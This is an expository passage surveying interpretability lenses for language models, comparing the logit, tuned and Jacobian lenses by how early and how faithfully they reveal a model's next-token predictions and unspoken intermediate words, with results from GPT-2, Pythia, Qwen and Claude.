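Gupta and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the tuned lens ranked the model's final choice top, using 100,000 passages for each model and part of speech. Determiners such as "the" reached the top around layer 5 on average in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers. Prepositions and punctuation also reached it early. For nouns, verbs and adjectives, the average was closer to layer 20. At layer 10, the top token was almost twice as likely to match the final choice if that choice was a function word or a punctuation mark.

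This partly follows from the previous result. If early layers rank "the" first by default, it will already be on top whenever it turns out to be the final prediction. Gupta and colleagues say that these words appear early because they belong to the initial guesses. They repeated the analysis using the last layer at which the token entered the top rank and found the same order. That rules out tokens that appeared once and vanished, but not a default that happened to survive. To show that the prediction of "the" was settled by layer 5, one would also need to know how often "the" ranked first at layer 5 and was later replaced.

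A few examples from GPT-2 suggest that the part of speech matters less than how much context the prediction requires. Balogh found that "Lincoln" is the top prediction after "Abraham" from layer 0. "Lincoln" is a content word, but the previous token is enough to predict it. In a prompt about the speed of light, by contrast, "second" reaches the top only at the last layer. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) applied the logit lens to GPT-2 on a sentence about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. After "figure" and "field", the correct continuations "in" and "of" appeared in an early layer and stayed on top, with probabilities that approached 100%. These examples are individual sentences, so they don't establish how general the pattern is.

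### Facts

Gupta and colleagues tested factual recall with prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", using only prompts that the model answered correctly, and grouped the answers by their length in tokens. A one-token answer first became the top prediction around layer 15 on average in Pythia-6.9B and around layer 20 in Llama3-8B. The first token of a longer answer became the top prediction only at about layer 25 in both models.

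The later tokens of an answer became predictable at much earlier layers than the first. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token became predictable at about layer 27 on average, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. The model has to retrieve the fact to predict the first token, but predicting the rest is partly phrase completion. When the model predicts "City", the text already contains "New York", so the task resembles predicting "Lincoln" after "Abraham".

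Gupta and colleagues suggest that longer answers need more layers because the model must anticipate the tokens to come. Their results for wrong answers weaken this explanation. They used another language model, Gemini 2.5, to find cases where the model gave a wrong fact and to mark where that fact ended. In these cases, longer answers did not need more layers than one-token answers. In every model, though, the second token of a two-token answer still became predictable at an earlier layer than the first. The finding about later tokens is therefore more robust than the one about answer length. Some results for GPT2-XL, the smallest of the four models, also rest on fewer prompts, with only 98 testing the first token of a three-token answer.

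### Copied words

Nostalgebraist's "plasma" example suggested that the next token may not become predictable early, even when it repeats something earlier in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a hypothetical illustration in which a twelve-layer model reads "A B C A B", and "C" enters the top 20 at layer 6 but ranks first only at the last layer.

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) give better evidence on late copying. They gave models classification tasks with worked examples in the prompt. The labels were right in one version and consistently swapped in the other, so that, for instance, every positive review was labelled "negative". They then used the logit lens to measure how well each layer favoured the true label for a new item, and averaged the results over 14 datasets.

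Up to a certain layer, accuracy was similar whether the examples in the prompt had the right labels or swapped ones. After that layer, accuracy kept improving with the right labels and fell with the swapped ones. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, this split appeared between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. When Halawi and colleagues removed everything after layer 16, accuracy with swapped labels rose from 37.4% to 47.7%. Removing only the attention heads after that layer raised it to 47.6%, while removing only the MLPs raised it to 38.0%. Information from earlier positions can only arrive through attention, so the late heads were probably retrieving the false labels from the examples.

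All eleven models in the study did better on such prompts when stopped early. The smallest was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The effect can be small. In GPT2-XL, removing the layers after layer 30 raised accuracy from 42.0% to 44.6%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points on each figure.

Whether the models lost the right answer in the late layers depends on which label counts as right. The true label became less likely there, but the label that continued the prompt's pattern became more likely, and training rewards the models for continuing patterns. As with the kinship stories that Curth and colleagues used, measuring only agreement with the final output would have missed the correct answer in the earlier layers.

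The position of the relevant information in the prompt also affects how many layers a prediction takes to settle. Kongmanee gave a model questions along with several documents, only one of which contained the answer, and compared the layer where the correct token first appeared with the layer where it became final. The token first appeared at a similar depth wherever the relevant document was, but it took many more layers to become final when the document was in the middle than when it was at the beginning or end. Recording only the first appearance would therefore have missed most of the difference.

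### Answer options

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to predict two separate things, that the answer is a letter and which letter it is. Gupta and colleagues found that in Pythia-6.9B, the valid options moved into the top ranks in the first half of the layers, but their order kept changing in the second half. On a sentiment task, "positive" led "negative" on average until the last layer, and GPT2-XL had especially extreme preferences for particular options. A valid option that ranks first in a middle layer may therefore reflect a default for the task.

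They checked this division with an intervention that doesn't rely on a lens. While a model was processing a multiple-choice question, they replaced the hidden state at the answer position with one from the same layer on a sentiment question. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D. When they did it in a later layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative", so by then the state carried the set of possible answers. The tuned lens predicted the layer where this change happened well for three of the models but not for Llama3-8B, where words outside the permitted set, such as "neutral", stayed among the top tokens.

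Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, argue that the choice between the letters happens abruptly. They applied the logit lens to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, ranked only the four option letters against each other, and looked for the layer at which the eventual answer rose most steeply in that ranking. Each model answered 100 questions from each of four datasets. The results for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, were:

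| Model | Layer of the steepest rise | Accuracy before it | Accuracy from it onwards | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |

Every rising accuracy curve has a steepest step, so finding one isn't evidence of a sudden decision. The evidence is stronger when the step is large and recurs at the same layer across datasets. Qwen is a convincing case because its accuracy goes from chance to its final level at layer 25 on all four datasets. In Granite and Llama, a substantial part of the improvement comes after the steepest step, so "hard decision" describes them less well. Llama's steepest step also moved from layer 18 to layer 23 on the hardest dataset.

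Aravindan and Kejriwal note that the larger models have their steepest step at a shallower relative depth. The four models come from four developers, so size is only one of many possible explanations.

The labels also affect how abrupt the step looks. When the options in another dataset were labelled with letters, Qwen's accuracy rose from 31% to 70% at the step and ended at 72%. With roman numerals, it rose from 27% to 57% and ended at 77%. The steepest rise was still at layer 25, but much more of the improvement came afterwards. The method also counts only one form of each label, so it would not count a right answer if a middle layer favoured "b" over "B".

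When Qwen wrote solutions to math word problems, the token it eventually produced also tended to settle around layer 25, though less sharply. The lower-ranked candidates showed no clear pattern.

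## Why does the logit lens fail in some models, and what does the tuned lens repair?

The layer at which a token first ranks top depends on both the model and the lens. The logit lens gives sensible readings in GPT-2, but it extracted little useful information from GPT-Neo, an open-source replication of GPT-3, when nostalgebraist tried it in 2021. Belrose and colleagues examined this failure, found similar ones in other models, and proposed the tuned lens to fix them.

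GPT-Neo-2.7B has 32 layers. On an excerpt from the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture of GPT-2 and its successors, the logit lens gave no plausible predictions before layer 21. It failed even with some help, because nostalgebraist had modified it for GPT-Neo so that the hidden state passes through the model's last layer before the output step:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_l + F_L(h_l))\big)$$

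The logit lens fails on Meta's OPT 125M and the multilingual model BLOOM in a way that is easier to miss. In more than half of their layers, the lens's top token is often the one the model has just read. A grid of these readings looks orderly because its cells contain words from the text, but it gives no information about the next token. We would expect the lens to return the current token in any model that uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding and whose layers preserve much of the original embedding.

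### Bias

Even where the logit lens returns plausible words, it can favour some tokens on every input. To measure this, let $\bar p(v)$ be the probability of token $v$ in the model's final output, averaged over all positions in a large sample of text, and let $\bar q_l(v)$ be the same average for the lens at layer $l$. Belrose and colleagues define the bias of the lens as the KL divergence between the two averages:

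$$\mathrm{bias}_l = \sum_v \bar p(v)\,\log_2 \frac{\bar p(v)}{\bar q_l(v)}$$

For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the lens gives a token on average 1/16 of the probability that the model gives it, and at 5 bits, 1/32. These are geometric averages, weighted by how often the model predicts each token. On the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although Pythia 12B has 75 times as many parameters.

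With a bias this large, we can't treat the readings at successive layers as a prediction that changes in response to evidence. If the lens gives "the" far too little probability at layer 10 in every sentence, that probability will rise over the later layers regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues compare this to a bettor who loses money by always changing the odds in a direction others can foresee. Gupta and colleagues found this error in Pythia-6.9B, where the logit lens underrated frequent tokens in the early layers.

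A lens with high bias must match the model's output poorly, because the KL divergence between two averages can't exceed the average divergence at individual positions. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens is therefore at least 4 bits away from the model's output on average. A lens with low bias can still be uninformative, since one that always returned the model's average output would have a bias of zero.

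### Where the errors come from

According to Belrose and colleagues, the logit lens fails in some models because later layers add vectors whose average isn't zero, a few hidden-state dimensions have very large values, and the coordinates drift between layers.

The toy model with the words "cat", "dog" and "the" shows the effect of a non-zero average. Its later layers added (1.5, −0.5, 0), which changed the top word from "dog" to "cat". Suppose they add this vector on every input. The logit lens leaves it out, so its logit for "cat" is always 3 too low and its logit for "dog" is always 1 too high. We can correct this by adding a constant vector $b_l$, here (1.5, −0.5, 0), to the state before reading it.

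In many models, a few entries of the hidden state vary far more than the rest, and their size differs between layers. In Pythia 12B, two such entries appear at layer 4 and then dominate the statistics of the hidden states. These entries cause trouble for the logit lens because, after normalization, a single large entry can flatten the lens's probabilities, as in the toy model. Training also fitted the model's output step to final-layer states, so that step may handle a state badly if the large entries are missing or have a different size.

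To measure drift, Belrose and colleagues computed a covariance matrix for each layer, which records how strongly each pair of entries varies together. They compared two layers' matrices $C_i$ and $C_j$ with a cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(C_i, C_j) = \frac{\langle C_i, C_j\rangle}{\|C_i\|\,\|C_j\|}$$

Here $\langle C_i, C_j\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. With the two large dimensions of Pythia 12B removed, the similarity fell smoothly as the layers got further apart. Many models also showed a sharp change just before the output. This fits the idea that features change direction from layer to layer, but doesn't prove it, because covariance would also change if every old feature kept its direction and later layers added new ones.

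### How the tuned lens works

The tuned lens corrects for all of these at once by applying a trained affine map, called a translator, to the hidden state before the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ replaces the average of what the later layers add, which the logit lens leaves out. The matrix $A_l$ can rotate, stretch and mix coordinates, so it can undo drift and shrink dimensions that are too large. In the earlier example, a quarter turn changed the toy model's reading from "dog" to "cat". An $A_l$ that turned the first two coordinates back would restore "dog".

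Each layer has its own translator, trained on ordinary text. At each position, the model produces a hidden state $h_l$ at layer $l$ and a final distribution $p$. The translator and the output step turn $h_l$ into a distribution $q_l$, and the loss $D(p \,\|\, q_l)$ measures how far $q_l$ is from $p$. Training changes only the translator's parameters, $A_l$ and $b_l$, while the model's layers, final normalization and unembedding stay frozen.

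The tuned lens starts as an exact copy of the logit lens, with $A_l$ set to the identity matrix and $b_l$ to zero, so any difference between the two comes from training. Belrose and colleagues used 250 updates of about 262,000 tokens each, or some 66 million tokens in total. Training a full set of translators took them less than an hour on eight graphics processors.

For GPT-2 Small, each layer's translator has 768 × 768 + 768 parameters, or about 0.6 million, while a new unembedding matrix for that layer would have 38.6 million. Belrose and colleagues also trained new unembedding matrices, but this took more data and often gave worse predictions.

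Each translator is trained to match the model's output, including its mistakes, rather than the token that actually comes next in the text. Training therefore doesn't reward a translator for learning facts that the model doesn't know, which is an advantage over a probe trained on correct answers.

### What it repairs

Belrose and colleagues tested both lenses on models with about 100 million to 20 billion parameters. Across these models, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens and much lower bias. With BLOOM 560M, it predicted text substantially better whether or not both lenses kept the model's last layer. With GPT-Neo, both lenses always kept that layer, so the improvement there comes from the tuned lens's translator.

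The tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, so its lower perplexity is expected. Belrose and colleagues also ran a more independent test, based on which questions a model finds difficult. For 11 multiple-choice tasks, they used each lens to find the layer after which Pythia 12B's top answer to each question stopped changing. They also recorded the point in training after which the model's final answer stopped changing. If difficult questions take longer to learn and need more layers, the two should be correlated. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on every task and higher than with the logit lens on eight of them. On a task about whether two questions are duplicates, it rose from −0.34 to 0.59. The logit lens did better on the other three tasks.

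The tuned lens also made it possible to extend experiments by Halawi and colleagues, who gave models examples with swapped labels, to BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The logit lens was too unreliable in these models. With the tuned lens, BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models showed a pattern similar to the one in the original study, in which accuracy peaked at an earlier layer and then fell to chance by the last.

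A translator trained for one layer usually works on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss. In Pythia 12B, the loss was smaller the more similar the two layers' covariance matrices were (a rank correlation of −0.78). This correlation supports the drift explanation better than the covariances alone do, because it links the change in the statistics to a failure of the readings. The large dimensions also mattered, since a translator trained on a layer with them did worse on a layer without them than the other way round.

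Translators also transfer to fine-tuned versions of a model. Belrose and colleagues trained a set on LLaMA 13B and used it with Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, keeping Vicuna's own unembedding. On general text, the divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with translators trained on Vicuna itself, and on conversations there was no significant difference. A tuned lens trained for a small base model can probably be reused after light fine-tuning.

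### What the repair costs

The tuned lens can return the right token before the model has worked it out. In the toy model, suppose that the later layers compute their addition from the third coordinate of the earlier state (0.5, 1, 3), which the logit lens can't see. A translator can learn the same computation:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & 1 & -\tfrac16 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\1\\3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\0.5\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

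The result is the model's final state, so the tuned lens gives "cat" a probability of 0.79. This shows that the information needed for "cat" was linearly recoverable from the earlier state. But in the model, only the later layers turn that information into a prediction. Because the translator does this conversion itself, a researcher who relied on the reading would conclude that the prediction formed earlier than it did.

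At the embedding, none of the model's layers have run yet, so if a tuned lens returned "Lincoln" after "Abraham", the step from one name to the other would have come from the lens's translator. The translator's 768-by-768 matrix can't store every common pair of words, but it can store some of them, or approximations to many.

This also creates a problem when a model reaches its answer through an unspoken intermediate step. Suppose a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. A middle layer might represent "heart", but the translator is trained to return "four". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes an objection by Gurnee and colleagues that the tuned lens learns correlations with the output and tends to skip ahead to the final answer on such prompts. Partly for this reason, Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian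 lens, which uses the average linear effect of a layer's state on the final states.

An appendix by Belrose and colleagues shows a less familiar drawback of the tuned lens. They applied both lenses to vectors from the weights of a small Pythia model and to vectors from randomly shuffled copies of those weights. They scored each list of top tokens by how similar the tokens were in meaning, according to a separate set of word embeddings. For the output vectors of MLP neurons, the logit lens scored 0.080 on the real weights and 0.069 on the shuffled ones, while the tuned lens scored 0.163 and 0.153. The tuned lens therefore produced more coherent lists from shuffled weights than the logit lens did from real ones, probably because its translator pushes any input towards tokens that the model often predicts. A coherent list of words from a tuned lens is weaker evidence than an equally coherent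 one from the logit lens, unless the researcher also shows what the lens returns for random vectors.

Oskin objects to trained lenses on principle, because "understanding the explainer becomes part of understanding the model". The alternative in *Through the Looking Glass* requires no training. It puts each vocabulary token into the text in turn and records the vector that reaches a given layer's MLP. The resulting table gives each token's representation in that layer's own coordinates. These vectors represent tokens the model has read, and the table doesn't show whether they also match tokens it is about to predict.

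There are two reasons not to dismiss the tuned lens. An affine map can't carry out the nonlinear steps of the layers it replaces, so it can predict the model's output only where a linear approximation of those layers works. Belrose and colleagues also used a technique called causal basis extraction to show that the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens's output tend to influence the model's output as well.

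The logit lens tends to detect a prediction too late, because the model may represent it in other coordinates, and the tuned lens can detect it too early, so it makes sense to report both. In Balogh's measurements of GPT-2 Small, the two lenses reached half the model's final accuracy two layers apart.

### Does the logit lens still fail in newer small models?

Researchers still use tuned lenses on current small models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) applies them to Qwen 3.5 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B, among others. There is less evidence about how badly the logit lens performs on such models, and that evidence is mixed.

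*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, on five kinds of prompt with one-token answers, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". With the logit lens, the right answer was never the top token at layers 0 to 15, and accuracy rose sharply only between layers 18 and 24. A tuned lens detected the answers 2 to 5 layers earlier. If we trust the tuned lens, a difference in coordinates that an affine map can correct explains only a few of the layers where the logit lens misses the answer.

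Billa attributes most of the rest to nonlinear encoding, based on a small neural network that corrects the hidden state before the output step. On the sequences, this network gave the right answer more than 90% of the time at layer 5. But Billa trained it on the correct answers, so it could learn information that Gemma lacked or hadn't yet computed. On questions about capitals it reached 100%, while Gemma itself got only 60% right. The network could also have learned from its examples which weekday follows which, and continuing a list of weekdays takes little more than that. The zeros in the early layers may therefore mean that Gemma hadn't formed the answer yet, rather than that the logit lens failed.

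The logit lens should match the model's output after the last layer, but for four of the five kinds of prompt, its best accuracy at any layer was below the model's own. On the questions about capitals, the lens reached at most 28%, while the model scored 60%. The lens readings evidently differ in some way from the model's real output step. This difference is unlikely to explain sixteen layers of zeros, but it makes the exact layer numbers less reliable.

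The logit lens does better on Qwen3. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested whether the right answer could be read from the hidden states of Qwen3 base models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on questions they answered wrongly. The logit lens recovered the right answer for 27–33% of these questions, and a tuned version did so for 34–41%. A trained probe recovered it for 25–28%, compared with 12–14% for a control probe with randomized labels. Tuning therefore helps, but the logit lens already finds most of the answers that the tuned version finds. These results also partly address the concern that a tuned lens merely copies the model's output, since the output was wrong on these questions.

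Petrowitsch and colleagues compared decoders on Qwen3.5-4B. They fine-tuned the model to have hidden behaviours, then used the decoders to try to recover words identifying each behaviour from the weight changes. In 10 of 12 settings, the Jacobian lens gave these words a better median rank across the layers than the logit lens did. This suggests that the logit lens decodes the middle layers of this model poorly too, although the experiment decoded weight changes, not hidden states.

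In an exploratory check with a single random seed, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) repeated a logit lens analysis of yes-or-no questions with tuned lenses on 100 held-out prompts. The change didn't appear to affect the results significantly. The analysis used only a positive and a negative answer label, so an error that raised or lowered both equally may have had little effect. The bias of the logit lens is a bigger problem when the right token has to outrank every other token in the vocabulary.

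### Does it matter whether the embedding and unembedding share a matrix?

The logit lens works on GPT-2 but fails on GPT-Neo-2.7B, although both models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Gemma models also share one matrix. According to Lopardo and colleagues, so do Qwen3 models up to 4 billion parameters, while larger Qwen3 models and all Pythia and OLMo 2 models have two. Sharing reduces the parameter count proportionally more in small models. In Pythia 70M, the two separate matrices make up 73% of the parameters.

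One might expect a shared matrix to make early layers easier to read, but Lopardo and colleagues found the opposite. They trained tuned lenses on three pairs of models and measured the divergence from the final output that remained after training. These are the approximate values at the input layer:

| Shared matrix | Divergence | Separate matrices | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 9.2 bits | OLMo-1B-0724 | 7.0 bits |
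| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 17 bits | Pythia-2.8B | 7 bits |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 bits | Qwen3-8B | 12 bits |

In the GPT-Neo and Qwen3 pairs, the gap lasted until about layer 10. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the shared matrix mainly serves the output, which leaves the early layers with a poor representation of the input.

However, some of these values are too high to support that conclusion. A lens that ignored the hidden state and gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most $\log_2 V$ bits for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. This limit is 15.6 bits for GPT-Neo, which has 50,257 tokens. A limit of 25 bits would require over 33 million tokens, far more than any of these models has. The translators for GPT-Neo-2.7B and Qwen3-4B therefore did worse than that lens at the input layer, so their training had probably not finished.

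Unfinished training alone could produce the gap. In a model with a shared matrix, a translator that starts as the identity assigns high probability to the input token, so it starts further from the right answer and needs more training. Lopardo and colleagues used the same number of training steps for both models in each pair. Unfinished training is less likely to explain the OLMo gap, because both values are well below the limit, but those two models were trained on different versions of their dataset, and each comes from a single training run.

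## Can a lens show words that are neither in the text nor about to be predicted?

In the earlier example about the organ that pumps blood, the unspoken word "heart" does not appear in the text and is not the next token, which is "four". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed the Jacobian lens to find such words. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their main test model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is far larger than GPT-2 Small. Their results suggest that a lens can show unspoken words in large models, but the evidence for small models is thin and mostly informal.

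### From small changes to a list of words

We change one entry of the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $l$ by a tiny amount, run the remaining layers, and record how much each entry of the final hidden state changes at every position $t' \ge t$. Dividing these changes by the size of the original change gives one column of a matrix for each pair of positions $(t, t')$. In GPT-2 Small, repeating this for all 768 entries gives a 768-by-768 matrix for each pair, the Jacobian $\partial h_{L,t'}/\partial h_{l,t}$. In practice, backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the same numbers without any trial changes.

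A single Jacobian describes one pair of positions in one text. Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobians over positions and over a sample of ordinary text, by default 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

Each layer has one such matrix, and the lens multiplies the state by it before the usual output step:

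$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is exactly the logit lens.

The averaging matters because a state can have unusual effects in a particular prompt. In the heart example, pushing the state further towards "heart" might raise the logit of "four", because the model needs the organ to find the number. In most other texts, the same push would raise the logits of "heart" and related words, at that position or a later one. The average mostly reflects effects that recur across texts, so the lens should return "heart". (This is an illustration, not an experimental result.)

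The toy model with "cat", "dog" and "the" shows how the Jacobian lens can differ from the tuned lens. Its later layers turned the third coordinate of (0.5, 1, 3) into support for "cat". If those layers apply the same linear rule to every state, the average Jacobian equals the matrix $A$ that the tuned lens learned, and both lenses return "cat". If the later layers instead add (1.5, −0.5, 0) to every state, the addition doesn't depend on the state, so $J_l$ is the identity and the Jacobian lens returns "dog", as the logit lens does. The tuned lens can still correct for the constant with $b_l$.

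The two lenses also differ if a high third coordinate usually accompanies "cat" but no later layer uses that coordinate. The tuned lens would use the correlation, while the Jacobian lens would ignore it.

| Lens | Applied before the output step | Source of the map | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | nothing | none needed | What would the model output if it stopped here? |
| Tuned lens | $A_l h_l + b_l$ | training to match the model's output | What will the model output? |
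| Jacobian lens | $J_l h_l$ | average effect of small changes | What does this state dispose the model to say, now or later? |

### Unspoken words in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the state at "ook", a piece of "crookedly". "Orange" was the top token at a range of layers, sometimes with "lemon" near it. Other layers gave words for the task itself, such as "fruit", "thinking" and "imagine". In the last layers, the top token was "edly", which the model wrote next. When the side task was to work out 3² − 2, the readings at the same position went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven".

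They repeated such tests over many trials and counted a success whenever the target word ranked first at any layer and position. Even by this generous criterion, the success rate was close to zero when the prompt gave no instruction about the target. The rate was substantial with an instruction to think about the target, and lower but still above zero with an instruction to ignore it. However, merely mentioning the concept could raise the rate almost as much as an instruction to focus on it. The readings therefore show that an unspoken word can be present, but they are weaker evidence that the instruction caused it to appear.

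It's also unclear whether the state holds "orange" in particular. In another experiment, the model read lists of words. After one item, "shark", the lens returned "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". In 80-word lists from one category, nearly the whole category reached the top 25 at some layer within the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words already read were present at any one time. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model representing the shared category, which the lens displays as member words. The state may likewise encode citrus fruit in general, with the lens showing "orange" because it is one of the closest tokens.

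The lens can also show numbers the model works out. When the prompt asked the model to silently count the characters in each line, the researchers read the state at the line break after a 40-character line. The readings changed from "lines" and "length" to "forty" and near misses such as 39, 41 and "fifty".

In a related experiment with eleven passages, the numbers appeared only when the task required them. When the model only had to continue a passage with lines of the same width, the lens returned almost no numbers, although the model broke its lines in about the right places. When the model was asked for the count, numbers appeared at twenty positions in one passage. They appeared at even more positions when it was asked for the first letter of the count, although it never wrote the number.

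The researchers found a similar pattern with grammar. They gave the model a passage that called for an adjective next, and put one of two questions before it. When they asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readings. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions in the same passage. They got similar results for the past tense. Whenever they asked for the next word, the model predicted one with the right grammatical property.

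A question about parts of speech might also raise the ranks of "noun" and "verb", so those ranks would be a useful control. But the first condition is informative even without this control, because it shows that a model can use a property whose name doesn't appear in the lens readings. A word's absence from the readings is therefore poor evidence that the state lacks the corresponding information.

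A broader comparison used six kinds of prompt, including multi-step factual questions, arithmetic, rhymes and typos. Each prompt had a known intermediate word that was neither in the text nor the model's predicted output, and the researchers checked how high each lens ranked that word at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six kinds. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on factual questions and word associations and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens did worse than both, and it recovered almost nothing on the two kinds of prompt where the next token was a full stop or a line break. So the logit lens can also show such words, but less reliably than the Jacobian lens.

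### Which layers show them?

Gurnee and colleagues found that the readings in Claude are mostly noise until about 38% of the way through the layers. From there to about 92%, they contain words such as "orange" and "seven", and the same word tends to rank first at neighbouring positions. In the last few layers, the readings switch to the next token. The same proportions would put the useful range in GPT-2 Small at roughly the fifth to the eleventh of its twelve layers, but the boundaries may be different in the smaller model.

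The lens itself might cause the early noise. In the first third of the model, the directions that the lens assigns to different tokens are concentrated in a small part of the space, which limits how well it can distinguish one state from another. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers lack unspoken words or hold them in a form that the lens can't read.

They did find a change at the same depth without using the lens. They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the state moved smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% depth onwards, it stayed near one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. The boundary therefore probably reflects something in the model, although this doesn't show that earlier layers hold no unspoken words.

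### Does the tuned lens skip ahead?

The same comparison supports the objection that the tuned lens skips ahead to the answer. On one prompt, the model had to identify Mars to answer "red". The Jacobian lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens returned "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" below 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens returned "red" from 38% of the depth onwards.

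In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant $b_l$. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens didn't use the input in those layers. This supports the concern that the early readings of "the" in Gupta and colleagues' experiments came from the lens. But it isn't conclusive for GPT-2 Small, because Balogh's tuned lens did better there than a constant guess of "the" even after layer 0, so it must have used its input.

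The Jacobian lens has the opposite weakness. It matched the model's next-token distribution worst of the three lenses, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a feature because they didn't design the lens to predict the output. But this mismatch makes the lens a poor choice for measuring the layer at which a token becomes predictable.

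### Objections to the method

The lens can show only concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) used the lens's word directions to track uncertainty in reasoning models and, because of this limit, dropped every term that consists of several tokens.

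The lens can be informative where suitable tokens exist. In a preliminary test, Braun and colleagues compared states from pairs of prompts designed to bring out one kind of uncertainty without naming it. For ambiguity, the lens decoded the difference between the states as "ambiguous" and "ambiguity".

A list of tokens also doesn't show how the model relates them, for example when "spider", "legs" and "eight" all rank highly. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't make sense of the top tokens at some positions. Most of a hidden state's variance also lies outside the few word directions active at a time.

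Another objection concerns linearity. A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, but the lens multiplies it by the whole state. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out when this gives the best linear estimate of the final states. Let $f(h)$ be the average final state at the current and later positions, as a function of the hidden state $h$. The linear estimate with the smallest squared error has the slope

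$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

If the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, an identity Charles Stein published in 1981 implies that the average Jacobian equals $W^*$. For other distributions, the two can differ.

A one-dimensional example is $f(h) = h^3$, whose derivative is $3h^2$. If $h$ follows the standard normal distribution, the average derivative and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If $h$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average derivative is 1 but the slope of the best-fitting line is 0.6.

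Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, both this gap and the error from approximating a nonlinear function by a linear one were smaller in layers closer to the output. They suggest that this explains the noise in early layers.

The gap isn't necessarily a defect, though. The best linear estimate uses every correlation between a state and the output, which is also why a tuned lens can show "red" before the model has computed it. Gurnee and colleagues chose the average Jacobian because it measures effects rather than correlations. Nonlinearity is a more serious problem, because no matrix can reproduce a nonlinear computation.

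Yan and colleagues also examined what goes into the average. In each layer, a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' total size. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to a neighbour. The researchers built several versions of the lens from the same 200 text samples and tested them on Gurnee and colleagues' six kinds of prompt. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate word ranked in the top ten:

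| Position pairs in the average | Average count |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Largest 20% | 22.1 |
| Each position's effect on itself only | 17.1 |
| Effects on later positions only | 15.0 |

A lens based only on a state's effect at its own position does nearly as well as the full version. The lens's success therefore depends less on capturing what a model might output later than one would expect from its definition.

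Yan and colleagues say their work is still in progress. Gurnee and colleagues had already tried similar variations on Sonnet 4.5, including a lens restricted to same-position effects and one that used medians instead of means. Their results changed little.

### Does it work in small models?

Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether smaller models hold unspoken words as richly or as reliably as larger ones. In their experiments with instructions, the target word tended to appear more often in larger Claude models, which is a reason to expect weaker effects in small ones. Two informal replications, neither peer-reviewed, offer some evidence from open models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters.

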